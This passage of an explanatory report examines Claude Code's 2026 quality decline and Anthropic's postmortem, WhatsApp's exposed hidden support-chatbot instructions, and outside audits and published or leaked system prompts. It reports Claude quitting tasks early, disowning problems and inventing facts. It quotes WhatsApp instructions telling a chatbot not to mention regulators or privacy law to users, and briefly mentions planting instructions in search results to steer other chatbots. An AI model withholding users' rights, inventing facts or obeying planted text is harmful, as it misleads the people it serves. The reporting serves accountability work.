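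His most striking figure is less informative. He wrote a script to catch Claude trying to stop early or disown a problem, and it fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. He wrote it in response to that behaviour, so the earlier zero is little evidence that Claude had changed.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on GitHub and posted the same answer on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, and that Claude might have assumed no reasoning had taken place because it found none in the logs. His explanation does not refute the estimates, because they relied on the signatures.

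Cherny also named two changes that could have reduced reasoning. The first was adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model adjust how long it reasons, which Claude Code introduced on February 9 along with a new model, Opus 4.6. The second, by his account, came on March 3, when Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium. Only the first change came early enough to explain the mid-February fall. But adaptive thinking and Opus 4.6 arrived together, so their effects can't be separated using the logs.

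A user called noxa, who identified himself as the report's author, objected that he had set effort to the maximum and switched off adaptive thinking. He did not say when he had done this, but if it was from the start, neither change would explain his results.

Another user then sent five transcripts, and bcherny later replied that effort had been set to high on every request, so the new default was not the cause. Claude had not reasoned at all in the turns where it invented facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off. One person reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent the transcripts still got poor answers.

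### The theory that Anthropic was saving computing power

Many users said Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude, using a gaming term for deliberately weakening something. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* describes two supposed motives, to control costs or to free computing power for Mythos, a more powerful model that Anthropic was testing. Others called the alleged weakening "AI shrinkflation", meaning the same price for a weaker product.

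Anthropic was short of capacity. In late March it made subscribers' allowances run out faster during busy hours "to manage growing demand", and expected about 7% of users to reach limits they would not have reached before. *The Pulse* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said on May 6 that the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen about 80-fold. That week Anthropic rented a large data centre from SpaceX and doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits. Gergely, writing in *The Pulse*, observed that a weakened Claude Code had conveniently needed less computing. The shortage gave Anthropic a reason to weaken the tool, but does not show that it did.

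The audit tried to test the theory by comparing estimates of Claude's reasoning at different hours. If Anthropic were rationing reasoning, Claude should have reasoned less when demand was high. In March, however, the estimates were lower outside US working hours than during them, which the report described as the opposite of what users expected.

The report still concluded that Anthropic was rationing reasoning by load, because the highest hourly figure was 8.8 times the lowest, up from 2.6 times before the text disappeared. But the two highest hours are based on only 13 and 50 entries. Without them, the ratio is about 2.6, the same as before.

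Other popular evidence was weaker. BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models invent facts, announced on April 12 that Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called this proof of nerfing. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first run had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks included in both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Another viral post claimed that someone had measured Claude as 67% "dumber". That figure matches the audit's estimate of how much shorter Claude's reasoning was in late February, but reasoning length is not a measure of intelligence.

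Cherny replied "This is false" to the accusation that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude. His colleague Thariq Shihipar said Anthropic does not degrade its models to serve demand. The analyst Patrick Moorhead asked Claude about the theory, and it replied that the most extreme version "overstates what happened". Claude had no more access to Anthropic's motives than Grok had to X's reasons for suspending it.

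### The postmortem of April 23

Three weeks after Laurenzo's complaint, Anthropic blamed three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products. Neither the model nor the service that lets programmers send it requests directly had changed. Northline's chatbot would have been unaffected if it used that service.

| Dates in 2026 | What changed | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default effort fell from high to medium | People who had not chosen their own setting |
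| March 26 to April 10 | A fault kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning | People who returned to a session after more than an hour |
| April 16 to 20 | A line in the system prompt limited the length of answers | Anyone using Claude Code with the latest models |

Anthropic lowered the effort deliberately because, at high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had been slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The program displayed a notice about the change, and users could reverse it, but most left the setting alone.

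The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user came back to an idle session, but it cleared it at every turn. Anthropic thinks this also used up people's allowances faster, because its servers had to reprocess text they could otherwise have retrieved from temporary storage.

The prompt line capped final answers at 100 words and the text between tool calls at 25. Anthropic withdrew it after an evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and the new Opus 4.7. The company said the harm arose in combination with other prompt changes and did not name the evaluation, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop a developer would have noticed.

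Suppose three developers use the same forum. The first keeps the default effort and starts a new session every morning, so her tool gets worse on March 4 and recovers on April 7. The second always chooses high effort but leaves sessions open overnight, and he has trouble from March 26 to April 10. The third chooses high effort and starts a new session each day, and notices only the terse answers after April 16. Someone reading the forum sees almost continuous complaints from early March to April 20 and reasonably concludes that Claude has been declining for seven weeks, though none of the three developers experienced that.

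Anthropic's staff had trouble seeing the problems because many used versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one. An experiment on the company's internal servers made the fault harder to reproduce. A separate change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the fault in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The fault had also passed several human and automated reviews.

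Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", but Willison, who had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem, estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Tests designed around the usage engineers expect can easily miss a fault that many users encounter.

### Which complaints the dates can explain

The prompt line cannot have caused any complaint made before April 16, so it does not explain Laurenzo's post, any session in the audit or most of the backlash. The hidden instruction was real and probably did some harm, but only in the last four days of an episode that lasted weeks.

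The fault that discarded reasoning overlaps with only the final week of benvanik's logs. For most of March, the lower default effort is the only one of Anthropic's three causes that fits, and it would not have affected him if he had already chosen maximum effort. It also came after the largest fall in how much Claude read. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* correctly says that the audit's symptoms "align closely" with the three causes, but the dates do not match. The postmortem does not explain the February decline or discuss adaptive thinking, which Cherny had suspected earlier in April.

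The fault better explains some complaints from people who had chosen their own settings. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude had been sloppy and repetitive for two weeks even though he had "set effort to max". *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quoted him on April 14, four days after Anthropic repaired the fault. If he often returned to idle sessions, the fault could account for much of what he saw.

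Accounts also differ on when the lower default ended. The postmortem gives April 7 and mentions no exceptions. But according to VentureBeat, the change log for that day recorded a return to high effort for business customers and people who paid by use, and did not list individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. Some of those subscribers may have stayed on medium longer.

InfoQ reports two complaints that the postmortem did not settle. Users found that Claude Code passed some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that this was visible only in the detailed logs. Another user said instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic had removed the length limit. His own script improved the results, which InfoQ took as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script targeted five different failings, including not rereading sources, so its success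 cannot show that the length limit was responsible.

### Whether the weakening was deliberate

Developers were right that Claude Code had got worse, and partly right about the cause, since Anthropic had reduced how much Claude reasoned by default. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic was secretly rationing computing power. The fault that made the servers process the same text again counts against that theory, because it wasted some of the computing power Anthropic was supposedly trying to save.

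The motive for lowering the effort is less clear. Anthropic emphasised speed, but it also wanted people's usage allowances to last longer, and Cherny called the new setting a "sweet spot" between intelligence, speed and cost. Less reasoning makes answers faster and uses less computing, so the decision would serve either aim. One commenter quoted by InfoQ thought the company had cleared old reasoning to cut costs and that speed was "a convenient excuse". Only internal discussions could settle this, and Anthropic has not published any.

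The postmortem's statement that "we never intentionally degrade our models" covers the models but not Claude Code's settings. It can be true even though Anthropic knowingly accepted a slightly less intelligent product by default, since someone paying for Claude Code gets the model and the settings together.

A smaller dispute followed the same course. From nearly 120,000 logged requests, a user worked out that Claude Code had started keeping conversations in temporary storage for five minutes instead of an hour. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed that the company had deliberately made the change on March 6. He said it was not a downgrade, because storing a conversation for an hour costs more at the start and saves money only if the user comes back often enough. The user could tell from the logs that the storage time had changed, but not whether the change made the service worse overall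 or why Anthropic wanted it.

### Black box gaslighting

Many developers said Anthropic had "gaslit" them. Kelley Cotter had already applied the word to technology companies in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, a study of Instagram influencers who believed the platform was quietly showing their posts to fewer people. She interviewed 17 of them and read what others had written online. She uses "black box gaslighting" to mean that a platform uses its perceived authority over its algorithms to make users doubt what they know about them and to undermine credible criticism.

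Parts of the Claude Code episode fit this pattern. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that Anthropic's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company closed Laurenzo's complaint while Cherny was finding signs of a problem in another user's transcripts. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, complained that people who dismissed such concerns "make you start questioning the quality of your own work". Noxa made a similar point about other users, who kept telling him to write better prompts.

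Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open and told Nolan it had documented the causes "in full". Its conduct was more helpful than the term suggests. Cherny's first reply confirmed two real changes and told people how to reverse them, so they could test his explanation. He then published a finding that contradicted part of it. The company says it began investigating in early March but at first could not reproduce the problems or distinguish the reports from ordinary variation. An engineer who says he cannot find a fault, because his own version doesn't have it, is making a mistake rather than trying to manipulate users.

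The term therefore describes some users' experience better than Anthropic's intentions. It can also make a company's denials seem less credible than they are. Developers had correctly noticed that the tool was worse, but many had also concluded that Anthropic was rationing reasoning by the hour, which the audit's own figures do not support. It was reasonable to deny the rationing, but the denials did harm because they were broad enough to cast doubt on the decline as well.

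Cotter also warns that a platform's version of the truth is only partial. The postmortem is the best available evidence on the faults, but it too is partial, because it leaves out adaptive thinking.

### Reddit's view of new models, and later complaints

Axios mentions habituation as another possible explanation for the complaints. People get used to a model that once seemed magical and start to notice its flaws, as Willison had suggested when users said in 2023 that GPT-4 was getting worse.

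*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examined how opinion on Reddit changed around model releases. The study collected 668,063 posts from October 2022 to December 2025 and used a language model to rate the sentiment of those about a single model or provider as positive, negative or neutral. Opinion of OpenAI's models steadily worsened in the roughly 14 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Either habituation or a real decline in the models' quality would produce that pattern.

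Opinion of Anthropic, by contrast, improved between late 2023 and late 2025, as positive posts rose from about 20% to 35% and negative ones fell from 49% to 27%. Of the three most discussed companies, only Anthropic showed such a trend, and its releases improved opinion more on average than its rivals' releases did. The backlash of spring 2026 therefore didn't just continue a long decline in opinion of the company, although satisfied users may also have had higher expectations.

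The improving trend also covers the weeks of server faults in 2025. Average opinion can rise while a serious fault affects some users, so a company that watched only the average could miss the fault.

Complaints continued after the postmortem. One user told Anthropic that Claude Code had been "barely usable" for the past couple of days, although all three repairs were complete by April 20. Opus 4.7 had scored much higher on standard tests but received a mixed reception, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). In July, AMD, Laurenzo's employer, announced that it would use Claude across its software and engineering teams. But Anthropic was agreeing to use AMD's chips at the same time, as Fortune (2026) reports, so the deal is weak evidence that AMD's engineers thought the tool had recovered.

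The safeguard that weakened some of Claude Fable 5's answers without notifying users bears more directly on Anthropic's denials. Anthropic released the model in June, about seven weeks after writing that it never intentionally degraded its models. The company gave safety, not demand, as the reason for the safeguard, so the safeguard isn't evidence that Anthropic secretly weakened Claude Code in March. But it gave users good reason to ask exactly what the denial covered.

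## WhatsApp's help pages in 2026: instructions not to mention regulators

WhatsApp disclosed instructions for its support chatbot by accident, in the code of its public help pages, whereas Anthropic disclosed Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard in its own report. Dan Saltman noticed the WhatsApp instructions on October 8, 2026. He founded Redact, which sells software for deleting old posts and messages. In two of them, WhatsApp told the chatbot not to mention privacy regulators or privacy law. The wording of the instructions is unusually well documented, but Redact did not test whether the chatbot followed them.

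### The hidden blocks

A web browser displays only part of what a server sends it. On some WhatsApp help pages, the part not displayed included paragraphs of ordinary English near the label "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude". "LLM" stands for large language model (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*). Anyone could read these paragraphs in the page's source code.

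After the first discovery, Saltman read all 545 pages that the help centre links to and saved a copy of each (*WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, 2026). He found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of the pages. Most were harmless. According to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages Telling Its AI Chatbot Not to* (2026), they clarified terms that people confuse, directed questions to the right page or described paid plans. One protected users by forbidding the chatbot to suggest that anyone enter a false age.

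The first of the two important blocks was on the page about deleting an account. Users can delete a WhatsApp account only in the app, on their main phone and with a working number. Anyone who has lost the phone or the number has to wait for WhatsApp to delete the account. According to a visible note on the page, WhatsApp deletes deactivated accounts after 30 days and generally deletes inactive ones after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. The hidden block contained the same periods and the instruction, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." The chatbot was also not to suggest that WhatsApp could delete the account manually, or to recommend using a different phone with an active number.

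The second, on the page about reporting and blocking, applied once a user mentioned legal action, lawyers or courts. From then on, the chatbot was not to discuss WhatsApp's liability or refer to its terms of service or privacy policy. It was also not to cite or interpret privacy laws, "including when a user raises them directly". The block's examples were the GDPR (the European Union's main privacy law) and its counterparts in Brazil and California. For legal matters, users were to consult "a qualified legal professional".

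A few other blocks were also restrictive. For someone who had lost their number, waiting was "the ONLY correct answer". When asked about a report against another user, the chatbot was to say that WhatsApp handled it internally and give no further steps or timeframes.

### What WhatsApp tells Europeans in its privacy policy

In its privacy policy for Europe, in force since July 2, 2026, WhatsApp (2026) tells users that they can complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, or to any other competent authority. The chatbot was instructed to leave out this advice when talking to people who could not delete their accounts, who had more reason than most to want it. Once a user had mentioned a lawyer, the chatbot could not even refer them to that policy.

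The policy is closer to the hidden text on deletion. WhatsApp acknowledges a right to have personal information erased, but directs people to tools inside the app, which someone without the phone can't use. There may also be a good reason not to promise manual deletion. If the support team deleted accounts for anyone who claimed to have lost a phone, people could have strangers' accounts deleted.

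Saltman writes that the only answer for a locked-out person was to wait up to a year, which is the American figure. In Europe the wait is generally about four months, and removing the data can then take up to 90 days more, according to the policy. The hidden block left out the word "generally", so a chatbot that followed it would have given people a firmer promise than WhatsApp makes in public.

### Page code and web archives as evidence

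These words came directly from WhatsApp's server, rather than from a model, which can invent or alter a prompt when reciting it. They are like the configuration file where Northline's engineer found the line about refunds, but WhatsApp had sent its text to everyone who opened the page.

Redact has a commercial interest in people worrying about their data, but readers don't have to rely on its copies alone. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves web pages, has a copy of the account deletion page from October 9 that includes the instructions and one from October 18 that does not. The Archive fetches pages directly from WhatsApp's server, so Saltman could have asked it to save a page but could not have chosen what the page contained. In his own checks, both important blocks were still there at 21:40 UTC on October 15, and all 102 blocks were gone by 02:08 UTC on October 18.

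WIRED journalists examined the archived copies from October 9 and confirmed the instructions, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on WIRED's coverage. WhatsApp spokesman Joshua Breckman then told WIRED that the blocks were meant for the company's own chatbot, which people reach by messaging WhatsApp Support.

Breckman's confirmation made clear which chatbot the instructions were for. The code had not, because "LLM" does not identify a particular model. *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Redact's finding that WhatsApp's server also sent the blocks to the programs that collect pages for Google and Bing. It was therefore reasonable to suspect that WhatsApp was trying to influence other companies' chatbots, as an outsider might by planting an instruction in a search result. One block named WhatsApp's support chatbot,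 which made this less likely even before Breckman replied. Other assistants may still have read the text while looking up a help page, though a model that follows OpenAI's ranking of instructions should give it no authority.

An archived copy shows what a page contained when somebody saved it, but not when the text first appeared. Regular copies can date a change much more closely. Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms and policies, does this for privacy policies. For example, *WhatsApp collects more data from customer support and the official chatbot* (Duong, 2026) recorded a change to WhatsApp's policy on March 27, 2026. Under the new text, WhatsApp also collects details such as the app version and error codes from people who contact support. A similar record of help pages would be useful to auditors only if it kept the source code, because a copy of the displayed text would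 have missed all 102 blocks.

### Whether the chatbot followed the instructions

The Hacker News points out that Redact read the chatbot's instructions but not its answers. Before the blocks disappeared, a tester could have told the chatbot 100 times that they had lost their phone and wanted to complain, and counted how often it named a regulator. If it never did, that would have been consistent with the instruction, but training or a general order to discuss only WhatsApp could have had the same effect. Only WhatsApp could run the ablation needed to separate these causes.

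The effect also depends on how the text reached the model. The label suggests that WhatsApp's software gave the model each block along with the help page containing it. If so, a block affected only conversations in which the model received that page. Someone who mentioned a lawyer while asking about account deletion might never have triggered the instruction about legal action, because it was on the page about reporting and blocking. If the software gave the model every page at once, the instruction would have applied much more widely. WhatsApp has not explained which it did.

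The wording of the ban on recommending regulators doesn't show why it was written. Like the ban on goblins, it may have been written to correct something the chatbot was already doing. Perhaps the chatbot had been sending locked-out users to regulators and an employee wanted it to stop. In that case the chatbot was able to give the advice, and the instruction probably made it do so less often. But a cautious lawyer could also have written it before the chatbot had answered anyone.

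Nobody outside WhatsApp knows how long the instructions were in use. An older archived copy might show when they first appeared on the pages, but the chatbot could have been receiving them long before the bug exposed them. The blocks disappeared after WIRED contacted the company, according to Cornelißen, and Breckman said WhatsApp had fixed the bug. Fixing the public pages would not change the chatbot's instructions, so the chatbot could still be receiving them.

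The number of people affected is also unknown. It may be small for the block about deletion, because someone who has lost their phone cannot easily message WhatsApp Support from the account they want to delete, though they could write from another account or someone else's phone.

Some coverage nevertheless assumed that the instructions had worked. InternetUA's headline states that WhatsApp deliberately blocked the AI's advice on protecting users. Rijo writes that the notes "kept people from hearing about" their rights. Both claims are true only if the chatbot followed its instructions and would otherwise have mentioned those rights.

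### WhatsApp's defence

Breckman gave WIRED one explanation for how the text became public and another for its content. The first, that a bug exposed it, is easy to believe. WhatsApp gained nothing by publishing embarrassing instructions among dozens of dull ones, and the label looks like part of an internal system. The Hacker News' headline, that WhatsApp "hid" instructions in help pages, suggests that the company put them there deliberately, but WhatsApp says it never meant them to be on the public pages. Redact found no such blocks on the 300 help pages it read from Facebook and Instagram, which share WhatsApp's system. This fits a fault that affected only WhatsApp's pages, although the other two services may have had no notes to expose.

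Breckman's second explanation was that WhatsApp wants its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". This fits the block about legal action fairly well. Under that block, the chatbot was not to assert that the company "is or is not responsible for any damages", so it could neither defend WhatsApp nor criticise it. Companies have ordinary reasons for such caution. Cornelißen cites a ruling against Google by a court in Aachen, Germany, as evidence that a chatbot's answer legally counts as the company's own statement.

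But even that block was broader than it needed to be to avoid giving legal advice. A user who mentioned a lawsuit and asked what the GDPR was would have got no answer. The chatbot could suggest a lawyer, who usually charges, but could not cite the law that requires a regulator to examine complaints for free.

The explanation hardly fits the block about deleting accounts, which applied to people who had only lost a phone or a number and had not mentioned the law. Cornelißen accepts that a support chatbot should not assess lawsuits, but objects that telling people a regulator exists is not legal advice. He is right, and WhatsApp's own policy gives the same information. A wish to avoid legal advice could explain why the chatbot should not predict whether a complaint would succeed, but not why it should avoid mentioning that people can complain.

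The wording shows that somebody wanted the chatbot not to recommend regulators, which is more than outsiders usually learn about intentions, but it does not show why. Critics can fairly point out that WhatsApp would benefit from fewer complaints. An employee might also have thought that a complaint would take longer than the automatic deletion and would only frustrate people. WhatsApp has published no internal messages or earlier drafts that would show which reason mattered.

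### Regulators by December 2026

The instructions did not change anyone's legal rights. A person in the EU can still ask for erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR and complain to a regulator under Article 77. But Cornelißen argues that a company should not filter out information that people are legally entitled to receive, and recommends a fixed answer approved by lawyers instead of a ban.

His point is more serious because Article 12 of the GDPR requires a company that does not act on an erasure request to tell the person that they can complain to a regulator. If a message to the support chatbot counts as such a request, and the chatbot left this out, WhatsApp would have had to tell the person some other way. No regulator or court is known to have considered the question in this case.

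By early December 2026, there was no public sign that Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) or European legislators had taken up the hidden instructions. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026), published on December 4, concerned AI agents that can read people's private messages and the use of personal data to train models. The DPC had obtained commitments from several unnamed companies not to train AI on private communications. It had been talking to them for weeks before it announced anything, so its silence about WhatsApp's chatbot does not prove that it has ignored the matter.

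WhatsApp may already be routinely deleting the evidence that would be most useful to a regulator's investigation. It generally keeps support communications for 30 days after dealing with them or 90 days after receiving them, whichever is sooner. If this policy covers chats with the support chatbot, the company would by now have deleted most of those that ended before October 18, unless it had a legal reason to keep them. Users who saved their conversations may have the best remaining record of what the chatbot told them.

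## What outside overseers can measure, read and demand

A bug made WhatsApp's hidden instructions public, but regulators can't rely on bugs to reveal instructions. Outsiders can check a chatbot by testing its answers, reading whatever instructions are public, or using legal powers to demand internal records. Testing requires no permission, and in autumn 2026 one researcher who ran daily tests detected three changes that most users would have missed.

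### The same questions every day

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked chatbots the same political questions every day from September 13 to October 12. He used the consumer apps for Mistral's chatbot, Google's Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each chatbot scored 40 actions by the last four US administrations from -5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country, and 15 hypothetical reforms, such as abolishing the electoral college, from 1 to 5. It gave a confidence rating and a short comment with every score.

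Vasilyev ran each set of questions twice in a row, in fresh chats, which gave him 16,500 judgments and a measure of chance. Claude's and Gemini's two scores for the same action on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average. Scores from consecutive days differed slightly more, probably because he shuffled the list each day. Against that background, three shifts stood out:

| Chatbot | Dates in 2026 | How its answers changed | What a user could see |
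|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | September 18–21 and 23–24 | Comments were 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less effective and less contested | A different knowledge cutoff, if the user asked for it |
| Mistral | From September 27 | Comments on presidential actions nearly tripled in length, and confidence in those scores fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5 | A renamed private mode, then a missing menu option |
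| Claude Opus 5 | Five days between September 15 and 21 | Scores of zero rose from 0.3% to 8.0% at high effort, and from 2.5% to 14.3% at maximum effort | Nothing |

Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no reliable information. On six days it gave August 2026, and on exactly those days its other answers changed too. If the cutoff had nothing to do with the scores, those six days should look like any other six of the 29 on which it gave a single cutoff date. But of the 475,020 ways to choose six of those 29 days, only about one in 2,500 produced a gap in reform scores as large as the one for the August days.

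A chatbot's statement about itself is usually weak evidence, but here it only had to change when the behaviour did. Vasilyev thinks Anthropic served a different model or configuration under the same name, but an edited system prompt could also explain the changes. Anthropic's French-language page *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) publishes that model's prompt, which includes a line stating the cutoff. If Sonnet 5's prompt has a similar line, editing the date would have changed the reply without any change of model, and other edits made at the same time could have lengthened the comments.

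Mistral had announced in its release notes a phased move of accounts to a new version of the app, starting September 14, but users could not tell from the notes when their own account would move. Mistral's documentation had named the models behind the old "Think" mode but did not name the model behind the new one. The model, the prompt and the tools may all have changed together.

Opus 5's neutral spell is the hardest to explain. It affected both effort settings, so the cause was probably something they shared, and it ended on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev picked out the five unusual days after seeing the data, which biases any test of those days, so he also compared all the days before the release with all the days from the release onward. Eleven of the 12 measures differed at the usual significance threshold, and chance alone would produce fewer than one such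 difference on average.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian-language page, lists a later version of the prompt from October 30, days before the midterm elections. That version has a new rule for questions about politicians, under which Claude adds "no verdict of its own on what is genuinely contested". Only the order of events suggests that Anthropic secretly tried out this rule in September, though someone could easily conclude from it that there was a hidden instruction. The neutral answers had stopped more than five weeks before October 30. Anthropic might instead have been testing Opus 5.5 under the old name, or changing its servers before the release.

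Vasilyev writes that he does not know the cause. When he checked on October 25, he found no change to Opus 5's published prompt during the experiment, but Anthropic publishes only one of several versions, so an unpublished one could have changed. As late as October 27, Anthropic's index page did not mention the other versions. By November 29, Anthropic had added a sentence about them.

The study also covered only one month and one wording of each set of questions, and Vasilyev could see only what the companies served to him. Mistral moved its users in phases, so somebody else might have seen the change on another day. A more reliable version would use several accounts in different places and start before anyone complained, because a tester who begins afterwards has no normal period to compare with.

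### How scattered complaints become a tested finding

An auditor has to choose questions in advance, and users collectively try far more things than any auditor would think of. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how somebody notices harmful behaviour in a system they use every day, and word spreads. People then propose explanations and test them, and sometimes the company fixes the problem.

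In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic picture previews seemed to favour white faces. They posted tests in which they swapped the positions of the faces and changed the backgrounds. Twitter's researchers then compared the software's choices over many pairs of pictures. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) reported a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people, and 8% in favour of women. The users were right about the direction of the bias, but the effect was much smaller than the most popular examples suggested.

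Users also suspected that the software cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their faces. Twitter's team found little sign of this, but *Auditing Saliency Cropping Algorithms* (Birhane, Prabhu and Whaley, 2022) found that such crops were common in full-length photographs of women in front of logo-covered backdrops. Twitter's result had depended on which pictures it tested. Similarly, Anthropic found the harm caused by the word limit in Claude Code only when it used a broader set of tests.

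*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos and colleagues, 2022) found that users' own experience of bias strongly guided where they searched and how they interpreted what they found. This helps them notice harms that experts miss, but it can also make them overlook unexpected explanations. Working in groups helped them make sense of their findings.

In *End-User Audits*, Lam and colleagues (2022) built a tool that turns individual complaints into a larger test. A user judged a small sample of online comments, and the tool predicted how they would judge thousands more and showed where they would disagree with software that detects abusive language. Seventeen people without technical training found problems that experts had already reported and some that had received less attention, such as the software flagging slurs reclaimed by the groups they target.

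A popular but wrong theory can lead people to look in the wrong place. In July 2025 people examined a line about political incorrectness in Grok's published prompt, but xAI later blamed instructions that outsiders could not see. In spring 2026 developers compared Claude Code's reasoning at different hours because they suspected Anthropic of rationing it. That comparison could not have found a fault that depended on how long a session had been idle.

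A tester can avoid this by recording the symptom separately from the explanation. "It stopped explaining refunds on Tuesday, in the app, with search on" is useful whatever the cause. The tester can then repeat the question many times and compare the results with older answers or another product.

Even a rough test like this saves a lot of work. Suppose a consumer organisation hears 200 rumours a year about hidden instructions, and 20 of them involve a real change in behaviour. If a quick test detects 80% of the real changes and wrongly flags 5% of the other rumours, it produces 16 correct flags and nine false alarms. Investigators who pursue only those 25 rumours will find a real change in 64% of them, compared with 10% if they pursued all 200. They will also miss four real changes, so they have reason to look again if complaints continue.

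### What Anthropic's published prompts leave out

Overseers can check some suspicions without a test because the instructions are public. In 2024 Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps. According to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*, Anthropic promised periodic notes on the current text for each model, at a time when most companies closely guarded their prompts.

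Opus 5's published prompt is about 22,000 characters long and covers Anthropic's products, refusals, tone, users' wellbeing and politics, among other things. A user who suspects that Claude was told to be brief can confirm it in a minute, because the prompt calls for "focused, brief, and concise" answers. A user who notices that Claude rarely uses the word "genuinely" will find that the prompt discourages the word.

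The prompt also shows that Anthropic can add instructions during a conversation. The company may send Claude a reminder when an automated check or some other condition triggers it, and it attaches the reminder for long conversations to the user's own message. The published text names six kinds of reminder but doesn't include their wording. A user whose chatbot becomes stricter late in a long chat could therefore be seeing the effect of an instruction that isn't in the published prompt.

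*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) shows that the published prompt history can be useful but can also mislead. In the prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic added a long section against reproducing lyrics. Two music publishers had sued the company over lyrics within days of the change, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. His guess about the motive is plausible, since the new rule would reduce a legal risk. But his only evidence is the dates, and Anthropic could have been planning the section before the lawsuit.

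The same update removed a line that let Claude end abusive conversations after a warning. When Willison asked Fable 5.1, its answer described detailed rules for ending conversations, located in a separate block of instructions that Anthropic adds when certain features are on. This is the model's own account, but the text was presumably in its context. If the account is right, Anthropic moved the policy out of public view, and a reader comparing the two texts would wrongly assume that it had been dropped.

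Willison notes that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork, its tool for office work. He had earlier found that the prompts it does publish omit the tool descriptions, the text given to the model on what each tool does and how to use it. These descriptions can affect answers a great deal, for example by encouraging or discouraging a web search.

Outsiders have built some of the missing change records. Willison's software checks Anthropic's pages once a day and stores each version with its date, so anyone can see which words changed. He uses an OpenAI model to summarise the changes because he worries that material in Claude's own prompt might influence Claude's summary. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* describes a similar public collection of prompts, which Ásgeir Thor Johnson maintains on GitHub.

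Published prompts also make experiments possible. Anthropic's prompt updates do not apply to its API, so a tester can send the same questions to a model there with and without the published text. This ablation leaves out any unpublished blocks that the app may add. Anthropic can run a more complete comparison, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports some results with and without the app's prompt.

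The difference between the app and the API matters for safety too. In its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by updating the app's prompt while it worked on a fix in training. A business that uses the model through the API doesn't automatically get that update, so an official who read the app's prompt would learn little about how the model behaves in other companies' products.

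### The text leaked in July 2026

In July 2026 a developer posted what appeared to be a system prompt for Opus 5 on GitHub. 0dev's *Claude Opus 5 System Prompt Leaked on GitHub*, a short and apparently automated summary, calls it the complete system prompt and gives its length as 34,000 tokens. The published prompt is about 5,500 tokens long, assuming the usual four or so characters per token, so the leaked one would be about six times as long.

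Much of the extra material concerns tools and memory. According to 0dev, a 230-line section on memory allows Claude to store only facts users have explicitly stated, and bans health diagnoses and the names of family members. Most users would probably approve of these rules, which protect their privacy.

Anthropic is not known to have confirmed the leak. The leaked text's opening largely matches the published prompt, though the two differ on web search and advertising. This match is limited evidence for the leak, because anyone could copy the public part and invent the rest. Willison's September conversation with Fable 5.1 is better evidence, because the model's output listed memory notes and tool instructions among the unpublished blocks. Anthropic has also acknowledged that it uses versions it does not publish. Claude therefore very likely receives much more text than the public can read,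 but the leaked wording is unverified, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it is complete.

### The case for keeping prompts secret

Keeping instructions secret can make safety rules harder to get around, and Neumann and colleagues list other legitimate reasons for secrecy. An attacker who knows the instructions can write text designed to override them. Companies also want to protect methods that took time to develop.

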